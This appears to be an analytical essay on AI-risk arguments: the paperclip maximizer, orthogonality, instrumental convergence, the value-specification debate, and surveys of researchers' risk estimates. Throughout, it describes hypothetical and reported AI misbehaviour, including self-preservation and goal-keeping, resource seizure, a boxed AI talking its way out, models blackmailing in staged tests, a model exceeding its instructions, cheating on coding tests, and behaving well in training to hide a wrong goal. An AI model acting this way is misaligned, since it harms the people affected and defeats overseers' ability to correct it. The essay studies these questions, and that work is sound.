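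By 2012 Bostrom had several replies to the objection. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth without being moved to act on it. Even if he was wrong, and moral facts do motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

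Bostrom borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how this could be. The man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't mind pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be very good at planning.

The weakness of this reply is that it protects the thesis by defining "intelligence" narrowly. A definition can't settle whether superhuman planning can develop without moral insight, so someone who thinks it can't will not be satisfied. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tries to settle part of this question by arguing for a narrower thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of Armstrong's cases is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing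 power. AIXI's reasoning stays the same whatever reward one puts into the formula. AIXI is a proof of concept that nobody could run, so Armstrong also argues the thesis for physically possible agents.

Some statements of the thesis claim more than Bostrom's does. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016), Yudkowsky's short summary includes the claim that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is roughly the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without having some motivation to do it. Bostrom's version is compatible with moral internalism, so an internalist can accept it and still reject Yudkowsky's summary. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

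### Why different goals lead to similar means

The orthogonality thesis alone doesn't imply danger, because a machine whose goal is to count sand might do nothing else. The danger comes from instrumental convergence. As Bostrom states it, some means would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he discusses are staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

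Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge. Most adults have a good reason to file their tax return, since not filing interferes with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

This difference bears on an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, which *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group post on Bostrom's book, quotes at length. Pinker accuses pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and asks why a clever robot would want to depose its masters. That is a fair reply to stories in which machines crave power, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maximizer, which has no wish to rule anyone and would use steel to make paperclips. Pinker also writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is nearly the orthogonality thesis.

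Of the five means, keeping the same final goals is probably the least intuitive. Humans often change their goals, and the journalist Martin Ford asked Bostrom why a superintelligence wouldn't. Bostrom answered, in Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, that the machine would have to judge the change by the goals it has at that moment. A paperclip maximizer that considers becoming a poet can predict that it would then make fewer paperclips, so the change is bad by its current goal. Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. A system at roughly human level might also scramble its goals by accident while hurrying to improve itself.

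Venkat Arun points out another way for the goal to decay. If the machines spread without central control, those that put slightly more resources into copying themselves and slightly less into paperclips will come to outnumber the rest, until paperclip-making is a leftover behavior. This is a good reason to doubt that the universe would end up full of paperclips. But the decay would do little to help humanity, because the machines would already have taken the resources by then.

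A more serious objection is that many goals give an agent little reason to acquire anything. The goal might be easy to fulfil, concern only the next ten minutes, or involve a strong aversion to risk. One participant in the reading group cited the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people rarely look for the best option and instead "satisfice", taking one that is good enough and going on to the next problem. The participant concluded that paperclip maximizers "have little to do with how minds will eventually be designed". Much of today's AI also works on tasks that users set and has no obvious long-term project of its own.

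The thesis covers a wide range of goals, but nobody claims that it covers all of them. Bostrom notes that an agent may not benefit from expanding if it lacks cheap technology or has rivals of similar power. He says that strategic considerations among such rivals complicate the picture in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". There is therefore good reason to expect a capable agent with an open-ended goal to seek resources, and much less reason to expect this of a system that answers a question and stops. The thesis does not settle whether developers will build the open-ended kind, on purpose or otherwise.

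### A goal that leaves no room for people

*Paperclip maximizer*, a definition Yudkowsky wrote with others, gives the imagined agent a score that rises in proportion to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. The trillionth paperclip is worth as much as the first, so the agent's goal is never satisfied. People affect the score only as material or as a possible nuisance. In his summary for Caplan, Yudkowsky writes that leaving a person alive has an "opportunity cost" because the agent could have made paperclips from the same atoms.

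Bostrom accepts that treating people well might sometimes be the best way to make paperclips, for instance while the machine still depends on human engineers. But he warns against relying on this, because if the agent later expects to do better without people, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

The natural objection is that designers should ask for less, such as making one million paperclips and then stopping. Suppose they score the result as 1 if a million good paperclips exist at the end and 0 otherwise, and the agent takes whatever action has the highest expected score. After making the million, the agent is only 99.9% certain that it has succeeded, because cameras miscount and some of the clips may be faulty. If it stops now, its expected score is 0.999.

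It could build better instruments instead, recount everything and replace the duds. Say that this would catch and repair nine errors out of ten, so that the chance of failure falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. (The repairs are essential, since a recount alone wouldn't change how many clips there are.) The agent would then be 99.99% certain, and the gain would be

0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009.

That gain is tiny, but stopping gains nothing, because the designers put the word "stop" in the instruction but not in the score. The score also doesn't count electricity, steel or the neighbours, so the agent goes ahead. Another round of the same quality gains 0.00009, and the one after that 0.000009. All the rounds together can never add more than 0.001, but at every step another round scores higher than stopping.

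This example adapts a footnote in which Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. The footnote includes two conditions that a retelling could easily drop. Using extra resources must have no relevant downside for the agent, and no other action may have a higher expected score. The result changes if the designers add a penalty for checking. Suppose each round lowers the score by 0.0001. The agent still does one extra round, which gains 0.0009 before the penalty, but it stops there because a second would gain only 0.00009.

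A limited goal therefore doesn't always lead to unlimited expansion. The designers then have to choose a penalty that covers everything they care about, since a penalty for using electricity won't stop an agent from draining a river. They could also tell the agent to stop once it is 99.9% sure it has reached its goal, which works in this example. But a rule that accepts any plan above a threshold also accepts destructive plans that meet it.

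Another member of the reading group proposed a more complete goal: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The commenter argued that a machine unable to understand the second half of this sentence couldn't understand the first half either. The point is reasonable, but the million-clip agent may understand its instruction perfectly well. It acts on its score, which includes only half of what the designers wanted.

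### Enough power

A paperclip maximizer of roughly human ability would be a nuisance at worst. In the old LessWrong entry, such a machine collects paperclips or earns money to buy them. It could end humanity only if it became much more powerful than everyone who wanted to stop it.

In 2003 Bostrom thought it plausible that the first superintelligence would be very powerful and "quite possibly" unrivalled, because of its superior planning and the technologies it could invent. He also thought that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days, and that even a machine on an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to let it out. For this last claim, the paper cites "some preliminary experimental evidence", a role-play in which Yudkowsky played the AI. Because the role-play tested how persuasive one human can be, it is rather weak evidence about machines.

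The main objection is that intelligence doesn't guarantee control. Inventions take experiments, factories and time, and other people will have powerful AI systems of their own. If no system ever gets far ahead of the rest, a paperclip maximizer will face competitors and police, as any other ambitious agent would. The usual reply is that a catastrophe doesn't require a sudden leap. The LessWrong entry describes a society that automates more and more of its work, until a system that is only just generally intelligent takes over the remainder through some narrow trick.

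Neither side can prove its case by reasoning alone, because the answer depends on how quickly AI improves, how many systems reach a similar level and how much of the economy they run. Someone can accept both of Bostrom's theses and still think a catastrophe very unlikely because they expect power to stay spread out. Much of the real disagreement about the argument is over whether it will, although public discussion concentrates on the paperclips.

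### Popular versions

One popular complaint is that the machine must be stupid, since no intelligent being would turn the world into paperclips. The old LessWrong entry addresses this charge of "super-stupidity". It says such behaviour would be stupid for a human, who would lose love, variety and life, but the machine loses nothing it values. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2003, when he wrote that the goal's seeming stupidity "relies on our full moral architectures". The complaint is about the machine's choice of goal, while the argument is about its skill in achieving goals. To answer the argument, a critic has to show that a machine can't have that skill without also having sensible goals, which returns to the dispute over the orthogonality thesis.

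The argument also applies to machines with several goals, although one retelling limits it to machines with a single goal, like the one in the original example. A machine that wanted paperclips, staples and clean desks would be no safer, since none of these goals includes people either. The machine's safety depends on whether people's interests carry enough weight among all its goals. Having several goals can help if one of them is concern for people and the others matter less to the machine the more they are met, because that concern can then lead the machine to leave room for people.

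Critics seldom mention that Bostrom recommended the single goal as a safety measure in the 2003 paper. He argued that a superintelligence with one clearly identified top goal would have no reason to change it, so if it started out friendly it would stay friendly. He called this "a good reason for us to build" such a machine. The same design produces the paperclip maximizer when the programmers get the goal wrong.

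In the most common version of the argument, someone has to ask the AI for paperclips. Envisioning's current glossary entry, *Paperclip Maximizer*, describes an AI "given the seemingly innocuous objective of maximizing paperclip production". In Bostrom's 2003 paper, nobody asks for paperclips, and the goal is either arbitrary or the result of a design mistake. An Economist article, which survives as Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, is closer to the paper because its AI "decides to amass as many paperclips as possible" without being told to.

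Bostrom himself has told the version in which people ask for paperclips. In the interview with Ford, he describes people designing an AI to run a paperclip factory, whose owner is delighted as output rises. The AI then becomes clever enough to see that it could make even more paperclips by taking control away from humans. Bostrom calls this "a cartoon example" and says that almost any other goal would do.

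The difference matters because it changes the remedy. Careful wording might prevent a problem that starts with a request, but it is not enough if a machine can end up with a goal that nobody asked for.

### Who thought of it first

The earliest known dated mention is by Yudkowsky. On 11 March 2003, he told the Extropians mailing list that he would be less disturbed if hostile AIs had any human qualities besides "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He used the phrase in passing, didn't explain it, and gave no sign that he considered the idea new.

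Bostrom presented his paper about four and a half months later, at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003. The paper appeared on his website between 29 July and 5 August. It cites Yudkowsky on two other subjects but credits nobody for the paperclips. None of this shows that Bostrom took the example from Yudkowsky. Authors submit conference papers well in advance, so he may have written the passage before March. The two men also knew each other's work well enough that the example could have come up in conversation.

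On Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018, Yudkowsky tentatively claimed to have originated the idea, saying "as far as I know, it's me" if it began on the mailing list that people had searched. He also remembers an earlier and fuller message, in which an AI's designers lose control of its goal and the most efficient way to satisfy that goal is to make tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the message. There is no public sign that anyone has collected the money.

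In 2026 someone gave the job to Claude, which reported searching the Extropians archive and the 21,302 messages of SL4, a list that Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and finding no mention of paperclips before March 2003. Claude also wrongly dated the first discussion of them on SL4 to June 2004. On 15 February 2004 Yudkowsky (2004) told the list that people who want something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", and he quoted an earlier message about "transforming everything in sight into paperclips". Claude reported on the archive with confidence but missed at least these two messages, so its failure to find anything before March 2003 is weak evidence that nothing earlier exists. An archive search also could not show whether someone had made the argument earlier in conversation.

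LessWrong's editors have given three different accounts of where the paperclip maximizer came from. In the edit history of *Paperclip Maximizer*, they first wrote that the example was "described by Bostrom (2003)", later that it came from conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and later still that it came from Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians. Yudkowsky wrote the earliest known mention, and Bostrom published the earliest known version with an argument around it, but nobody can say which of them thought of it first.

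### From paperclips to squiggles

The dispute over what the argument means is more important than the one over who made it first. In December 2018 Yudkowsky tweeted that the original idea described an "utter alignment failure", which leaves a superintelligence with a goal that looks random to humans. In his account, the most efficient way to meet that goal happens to be making "tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip". In October 2022 he complained about the version in which people ask for paperclips and get too many, and called its lesson "false and not valuable".

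The shapes are tiny because smaller ones take less matter to make. Suppose a machine's goal amounts to "as many smiling faces as possible", with no requirement about their size or whether anyone is happy. A face a few molecules wide counts as much as a person's, so the machine can make far more faces from the same material. If the goal is stranger than that, the thing that satisfies it with the least matter may look to a human like a meaningless squiggle.

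By April 2023, LessWrong's wiki editors had renamed the entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. According to a historical note in the entry, many people took the example to be about outer misalignment, but the intended lesson was inner misalignment, in which humans give the AI some other goal and its "internal processes converged on a goal that seems completely arbitrary". An earlier draft presented this as the original intention, but the editors changed it to say, more accurately, that Yudkowsky "has since stated" that it was.

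The revised entry is somewhat inconsistent. It introduces a machine whose goal is to make molecular squiggles, but some paragraphs later the machine is still making paperclips and building factories for them. The note also describes paperclips as a deliberately harmless example, whereas in Yudkowsky's account they come from the shape of the molecules.

Old emails lend some support to Yudkowsky's memory. The researcher Bill Hibbard had proposed that AI should learn to promote human happiness. Experts would train it to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. In a message of 29 May 2003, which Hibbard (2003) quotes in his reply, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a goal. He was describing the squiggle maximizer, though not by that name, two months before Bostrom's conference. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent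 mind would connect happiness with family life, freedom and friends, and would not build mannequins, just as he would not replace his wife with a doll and a tape recording.

The two were still arguing three years later, when Yudkowsky, as quoted in Hibbard (2006), described the problem as "general to supervised learning and reinforcement". Yudkowsky returned to the example in *Magical Categories*, a post from August 2008, with "molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He wrote that telling two photographs apart is trivial, but that working out from labelled photographs which new images count as smiles is much harder. A machine might learn a category that fits every training photo but also includes things none of its teachers had in mind.

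So the idea of tiny worthless objects is as old as he says. What nobody has found is an early text that connects it with paperclips:

| Date | Text | What the AI makes | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2003 | Yudkowsky to the Extropians list | paperclips | no explanation |
| 29 May 2003 | Yudkowsky to Hibbard on SL4 | tiny mannequins | training on signs of happiness |
| Summer 2003 | Bostrom's conference paper | paperclips | arbitrary, or a design mistake |
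| 15 February 2004 | Yudkowsky on SL4 | paperclips | no explanation |
| August 2008 | *Magical Categories* | molecular smiley faces | training on pictures of smiles |
| December 2018 | Yudkowsky's tweet | tiny shapes like paperclips | a complete failure of alignment |

The definition Yudkowsky co-wrote doesn't support his account either, since it describes ordinary paperclips and mentions neither molecules nor a training process that went wrong. LessWrong's own entry gave the literal version for years. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a catalogue's copy of that entry, still credits Bostrom. People can hardly be blamed for accepting the version they found on the field's own reference pages.

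"Inner alignment" is also the wrong label for what anybody meant in 2003, because the distinction between inner and outer alignment dates only from 2019. Yudkowsky could have had the idea before the term existed, but his mannequin example doesn't fit it very well. He objected that mannequins would satisfy the goal Hibbard proposed, so the fault was in the specified goal, which today would usually count as outer misalignment. The smiley faces are closer to inner misalignment if the machine's learned idea of a smile differs from what its training was supposed to reward. Yudkowsky's 2003 argument was about learning from examples in general and didn't separate the two kinds of failure.

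In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal, so the public did not misread him. It did add a request for paperclips, though Bostrom contributed to that change. The public may have missed what Yudkowsky had in mind, but he hadn't written it down anywhere people could find. The wiki's editors replaced the published meaning with one recalled from memory and presented the change as a correction. Several LessWrong users objected at the time that the two meanings are different ideas and shouldn't share a name just because they share an origin.

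The paperclip maximizer argument requires only that such an AI be possible. But people who present the squiggle maximizer as what a misaligned superintelligence would actually do with the universe are making a prediction, and they need a reason to think that training tends to produce goals best satisfied by tiny, repeated objects. One user asked on the entry's discussion page where anyone had made that case, and whether every misaligned AI was supposed to end up this way or only some.

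## Whether researchers predicted that AI would misunderstand people

In a popular account, early alignment researchers expected machines to take orders literally, like a genie, because no machine could grasp what people mean. Language models plainly can grasp what people mean. A chatbot asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building will not suggest blowing up the building. People who give this account conclude that the researchers were wrong and that the danger they described has mostly gone away.

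The researchers did not predict that a superintelligence would misunderstand people, and several of them wrote the opposite years before ChatGPT. But they did expect machines to master language much later than they have, and they worried about a related problem on which language models are real evidence. The popular account runs together three claims:

- an AI would not know what people want;
- it would know, but would not care;
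- people would be unable to write down the right goal, or to train an AI to have it.

Suppose programmers reward a system for every smile its cameras record, and it freezes everyone's face into a grin. If it doesn't know what people want, it believes the programmers are delighted. If it knows but doesn't care, it can predict their horror in detail, but it won't stop, because their horror doesn't lower its score. ("Caring" here means only that the system's goals include what people want, whether or not it has feelings.) The system counts smiles because goals are difficult to specify, and the programmers, who wanted happiness, had no way to put it into the reward.

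A chatbot's sensible answers refute the claim that AI would not know what people mean. They are weaker evidence about whether it would care, since an AI can give good advice without acting on it. The serious disagreement is over what these answers show about specifying goals.

### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is at the centre of the dispute. Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, a small time machine that keeps resetting the world until something its user has specified happens. It can also favour some outcomes over others. If it resets 99% of the futures in which a fair coin lands heads and 1% of those in which the coin lands tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

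Someone in a wheelchair wants to save their mother from a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so they hold up a photo of her and set it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre.

Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that, without the device, firefighters have a 10% chance of carrying her 30 metres away, and the gas main has a 0.01% chance of exploding and throwing her 200 metres. The device lets one future in 10,000 stand if she ends up 30 metres away, and one in two if she ends up 200 metres away. The relative chances are then

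rescue: 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001

explosion: 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005

"The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) imagines a device that grants wishes by changing how likely events are. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far away from it, and the building explodes, throwing her body out. Suppose the explosion was originally a thousand times less likely than a rescue, and the device made it five times as likely as one. The device didn't misunderstand the user, since it has no ability to understand anyone. It produced this outcome because the user asked for distance without specifying that the mother should be alive.

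If the user rules out explosions, she falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck. The user could add that she must survive, then that she must be unhurt and that the rescue mustn't traumatise her, and then decide how much the family dog's life counts. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if it includes all of human morality, because nobody can predict which of their values will be violated by the next strange way of achieving the goal.

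This is an argument about specifying goals. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to the essay, complaining that people misrepresented it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of those values, roughly the length of their shortest complete description. That length matters for what people would have to get an AI to want, not for what an AI could predict.

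Yudkowsky describes his argument correctly, but the essay invites the literal-minded reading. Genies in stories often twist words or miss the point, and an explosion is such a silly way to rescue anyone that a reader naturally pictures a stupid servant. The preface correctly stresses that the example isn't literally about AI, since the device is a time machine, but most readers probably took the lesson to apply to AI. One commenter assumed that it did. Rational Animations' video adaptation, *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), presents the essay as an explanation of why nobody knows how to make AIs follow complex human goals.

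### Knowing without caring

In 2013 Bensinger stated another part of the argument in the title of an essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He was answering people such as Richard Loosemore, who thought the usual scenario contradicted itself. Loosemore argued that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also be too confused to become powerful.

Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know the difference, and thought it should understand people's wishes better than they do. But he argued that programmers have to give the machine its goal while it is still simple, before it can understand what they mean. If they get the goal slightly wrong, the machine will later understand their mistake and have no reason to correct it. It could rewrite itself to want what they meant, but would do so only if it already wanted to. A participant in *Is the Doctrine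 of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong discussion of a similar objection, gave the same account of Yudkowsky's view, in which the AI would listen to people who protested against the drip, understand them and carry on.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a shorter version of the same exchange. An AI with the final goal of making people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. An imaginary reader objects that a superintelligence must know that nobody meant this. Bostrom replies that it may know, but that its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. *Superintelligence 12* shortens this reply to "Yes, it knows". Bostrom calls such outcomes "perverse instantiation", and a 2014 commentary from IEET, a technology think tank, adds that they are perverse only to us.

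Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom writes that a programmer who wanted an AI to promote happiness would have to define happiness, and then define every term in that definition, down to arithmetic and addresses in the computer's memory.

Russell's comparison with King Midas is only about how an objective is specified. In his 2014 essay on Edge, he observed that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extremes. A self-driving taxi whose only objective is a quick journey will go as fast as it can, whatever that does to the passengers. The god who granted Midas's wish could have understood it and still turned his food to gold, because Midas had asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

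The 2017 rewrite of MIRI's agenda combines the two points and adds the analogy that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

| Date | Text | Words | What they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Yudkowsky, on wishes | "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality" | The right goal is hard to specify |
| 2013 | Bensinger's essay | "no argument or discovery will spontaneously change its heart" | The AI knows but doesn't care |
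| 2014 | Bostrom's book | "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant" | The AI knows but doesn't care |
| 2014 | Bostrom's book | "Computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives" | The right goal is hard to specify |
| 2014 | Russell's essay | "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" | The right goal is hard to specify |
| 2017 | MIRI's agenda | "must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them" | The AI knows but doesn't care |
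| 2017 | MIRI's agenda | "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" | The right goal is hard to specify |

None of these passages supports the claim that a superintelligence would not know what people want. Bensinger and Bostrom both considered and rejected that idea.

### What Barnett argued

Matthew Barnett made the best-known criticism of the field on this point in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He agreed that MIRI's researchers had never thought the problem was getting an AI to understand human values, but argued that they had described two further problems and now talked as if there had only ever been one.

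One of these problems was to make an AI care about the right thing. The other, which MIRI called value identification, was to produce the right thing as an explicit function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't solve this second problem, because it might lie about them or say nothing. But anyone could ask GPT-4, the leading model at the time, whether an outcome was good or bad, and Barnett thought its answers were close to an ordinary person's judgement. This would give developers a specification of human values, though they would still need to make an AI care about it.

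In 2010, a team training a household robot to clean kitchens would have had to write a formula that rewarded a clean kitchen but penalized throwing out the wedding photos or harming the cat. With a language model, the team can describe each result in words, ask for a score out of ten, and train the robot on the scores. In the comments on his post, Barnett gave a general strategy of this kind an over 50% chance of working for human-level AI, assuming somebody also solves inner alignment and some other problems.

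The historical evidence for Barnett's reading is good. In a 2017 talk, Soares showed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. He then explained it as a problem of specification, in which Mickey's instructions had left out other things Mickey cares about. Still, the comparison invites the literal-minded reading at least as much as anything in Yudkowsky's essay.

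An undated page on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment, describes an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value. The page supposes that such a function "probably solves the whole problem". Barnett concluded that MIRI's researchers should now think alignment is somewhat easier than they used to, though their current arguments matter far more than their old ones.

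### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had not believed since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. This is consistent with his hope in 1998 that a superintelligence would turn out to be moral. He considers it fairly easy to get human values into an AI's predictions, but hard to get them into its preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need the bearings but was never held up by the lack of them.

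This convincingly answers the popular account, but it largely fails to address Barnett's argument, because Barnett had already said that MIRI never expected AI to lack understanding. Barnett later added a paragraph to make the distinction clearer, but he had already written in the version Yudkowsky read that the point was about judgements people can consult, not about what a model passively knows.

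Bensinger gave a better reason why caring is harder for an AI than knowing. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A system with false beliefs about chemistry will make wrong predictions, so it will probably do worse at biology and cooking too, whereas a system can be excellent at all three without valuing human welfare.

Another commenter objected that trainers can penalize bad preferences as much as bad chemistry if half of the training examples reward good conduct. Bensinger replied with the example of a system that is supposed to care about making diamonds but comes to care about calculating digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds for now will let it calculate more digits later, it will make just as many diamonds in training as a system that wants to make them, so training can't favor one over the other. The example shows that a system can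 behave well in training while having the wrong goal. It doesn't show how often training produces such a system, and neither side had a way to measure that.

Soares objected instead that judgement good enough for everyday dilemmas may fail once a superintelligence optimises for it. Suppose a language model marks plans almost perfectly, but gives top marks to one disastrous plan in a million. Someone who checks a hundred plans will probably miss the error. A system that searches through a billion plans will find about a thousand such plans, and if they score higher than any good plan, it will choose one of them. Barnett accepted that pushing a human-level account of values to the extreme could produce strange failures, and said that supervising superintelligence would need further work.

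Yudkowsky later added that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI's goals. The function has to exist as something physical, such as a person who presses a button or a program that returns a score, and a capable enough AI might learn to control the button. Barnett was more optimistic that people could keep control of the supervision, partly because judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it.

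The replies are weakest on the history. Bensinger doubted that MIRI had ever considered a function like Barnett's an important part of the problem, which is hard to reconcile with the Arbital page. Bensinger also explained that the cauldron was a theoretical puzzle. Nobody could write down a simple objective that is best achieved by filling the cauldron and stopping, and the agent that has to make a million paperclips poses a similar problem. That may well be what MIRI had in mind, but an audience watching a cartoon broom flood a room would have needed to be told. Bensinger conceded this point about emphasis, writing that in retrospect MIRI "should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment".

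Barnett is right that MIRI treated specification as a serious problem in itself, but MIRI's side is also right that GPT-4 did not solve the problem as MIRI had stated it. The function on the Arbital page has to be correct about every possible state of the universe, including those that only a superintelligence would think of, while GPT-4 gave good answers about situations that people describe in words.

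### Expecting understanding too late

The popular account makes one accurate criticism, about timing. A commenter told Yudkowsky that he had very clearly expected AI to understand human concepts only after it became superintelligent, or very slightly before. Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match people at science in general.

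The old texts fit this. In the 2013 essay, Bensinger warned that an early AI might be too simple to understand even an instruction to start understanding instructions. In his remark about programming languages, Bostrom assumes that programmers will have nothing better for defining happiness when they set the goal. People in the same LessWrong argument also cite the statement that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". It is easy to misattribute to Yudkowsky, who replied "Well said" when someone else wrote it in 2010. The claim is also weaker than it looks, because the writer compared the gap between the two abilities to the few decades between the first computer that could play legal chess and the first that could beat grandmasters, so the prediction could still come true.

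The timing matters because nobody can use an ability that arrives only with superintelligence. A model that understands people while it is still fairly weak can grade another model's work or reason in sentences that a person can check. Bensinger accepted that this opens up some research directions but denied that it solves a major part of the problem. This disagreement is about how useful language models are, and it isn't evidence that anyone believed a superintelligence would understand English poorly.

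People still confuse the two questions. One LessWrong writer cited Bostrom's line that the AI "may indeed understand" as evidence that Bostrom expected AI not to understand before it became superintelligent. When readers objected, the writer explained that Bostrom expected programmers to have no good representation of happiness when they set the goal. That is a reasonable account of the book, but the quoted line is about what the AI would know afterwards.

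About a year after the 2023 post, Barnett regretted its careless wording and restated its main idea. In Barnett's account, many people on LessWrong around 2015 expected developers to give an AI one specific but subtly wrong goal, which it would follow to a disastrous extreme. That fear was misguided about today's models, which usually do what their users mean. Barnett repeated that nobody had expected superintelligences to fail to understand English.

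This version is easier to test than the original because it concerns what models do, not whether they contain a usable function. But it is a different and less precise claim. One of Barnett's examples is an AI that "would misinterpret the instruction" to make as many paperclips as possible, which brings back the confused genie that the post was meant to avoid.

### What current models show

If anyone predicted that capable AI would not know what people want, they were wrong. Current models routinely work out what a vague or badly worded request means, and they can explain why blowing up a building is a bad way to rescue someone inside it.

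The evidence is mixed on whether models also act on what they know. In the fictional dilemmas that Anthropic published in 2025, some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead with it. This looks more like knowing without caring than like a misunderstanding, although it is hard to tell from a staged scene what a model would pursue elsewhere. The failures don't look much like literal obedience either. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol did more than its instructions allowed, whereas a system that followed them literally would have kept to them.

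Some of the evidence favours Barnett. Kutasov and colleagues' success with examples of ethical reasoning suggests that developers can use what a model already understands about ethics to change what it does. But a low rate of bad behaviour doesn't rule out Bensinger's pi calculator, which would also behave well as long as doing so served its purpose.

Specifying goals for AI has become easier because developers no longer have to define happiness in a programming language, but they still have to choose what to reward. A coding model that learns to cheat on its tests may still understand that its user wants a working program. Russell's Midas problem, in which a system pursues the objective it was given rather than the one people intended, can therefore occur even when the system understands what they intended.

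The more pessimistic researchers now worry less about how to word a goal than about what motives training produces. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that training will give AIs complicated motives too alien to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to this concern. People who hold this view expect AI to understand requests, so a model that understands them perfectly is no evidence against it. Better evidence against it would be a model that keeps acting on what people want in situations unlike its training, when it could gain something by doing otherwise and has no reason to think anyone is checking.

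## How likely and how soon safety researchers expect catastrophe

Most people who work on AI safety regard a catastrophe as a serious possibility, and a small minority regard it as nearly certain. Surveys of them usually find a median estimate between 10% and 30%. Public accounts are often much starker. According to an essay at Just Tech, a site of the US Social Science Research Council, "AI doomers" believe that once people build a superintelligence, it will outsmart them, gain enormous power and "ultimately destroy us all". The essay doesn't mention any probabilities.

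Some well-known researchers do think roughly this, but it is a mistake to attribute their view to everyone in the field. Surveys are the best way to check how many people share it.

### What the surveys asked

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and research centres in Oxford and Berkeley. Forty-four answered. He asked how likely they thought it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, first because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

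Neither question mentions extinction. One respondent complained that the wording could mean either a destroyed world or a future far better than the present but not as good as it could have been, and gave an answer somewhere between the two. Bensinger would count the loss of 10% of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, while the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for losing most of it. Citing this survey as showing a 30% chance of extinction therefore distorts it, even when the aim is to support the researchers.

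The averages also hide a split between the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI, whose mean answer to the second question was 80%, and those who named another employer, whose mean was 28%. So "they think doom is near-certain" was a fair description of some people at MIRI but not of anybody else.

Bensinger found less pessimism than he had expected. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his survey's first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 safety researchers from those organisations (58%) did so. If an insider can overestimate how worried his colleagues are, outsiders who know the field mainly through its most alarmed writers can easily do the same.

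Another survey from about the same time had 75 respondents, many from the same organisations. They estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, including through human misuse. This covers more causes than Bensinger's second question, so the answers should have been higher, but the median was only 10%. This is partly because of who answered, since MIRI employed 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and only 1 of 43 in the other. The answer format may also have had an effect. Bensinger's respondents could write any number, while the others chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which can suggest that low answers are normal.

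The most recent figures come from a February 2026 survey of the people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published.

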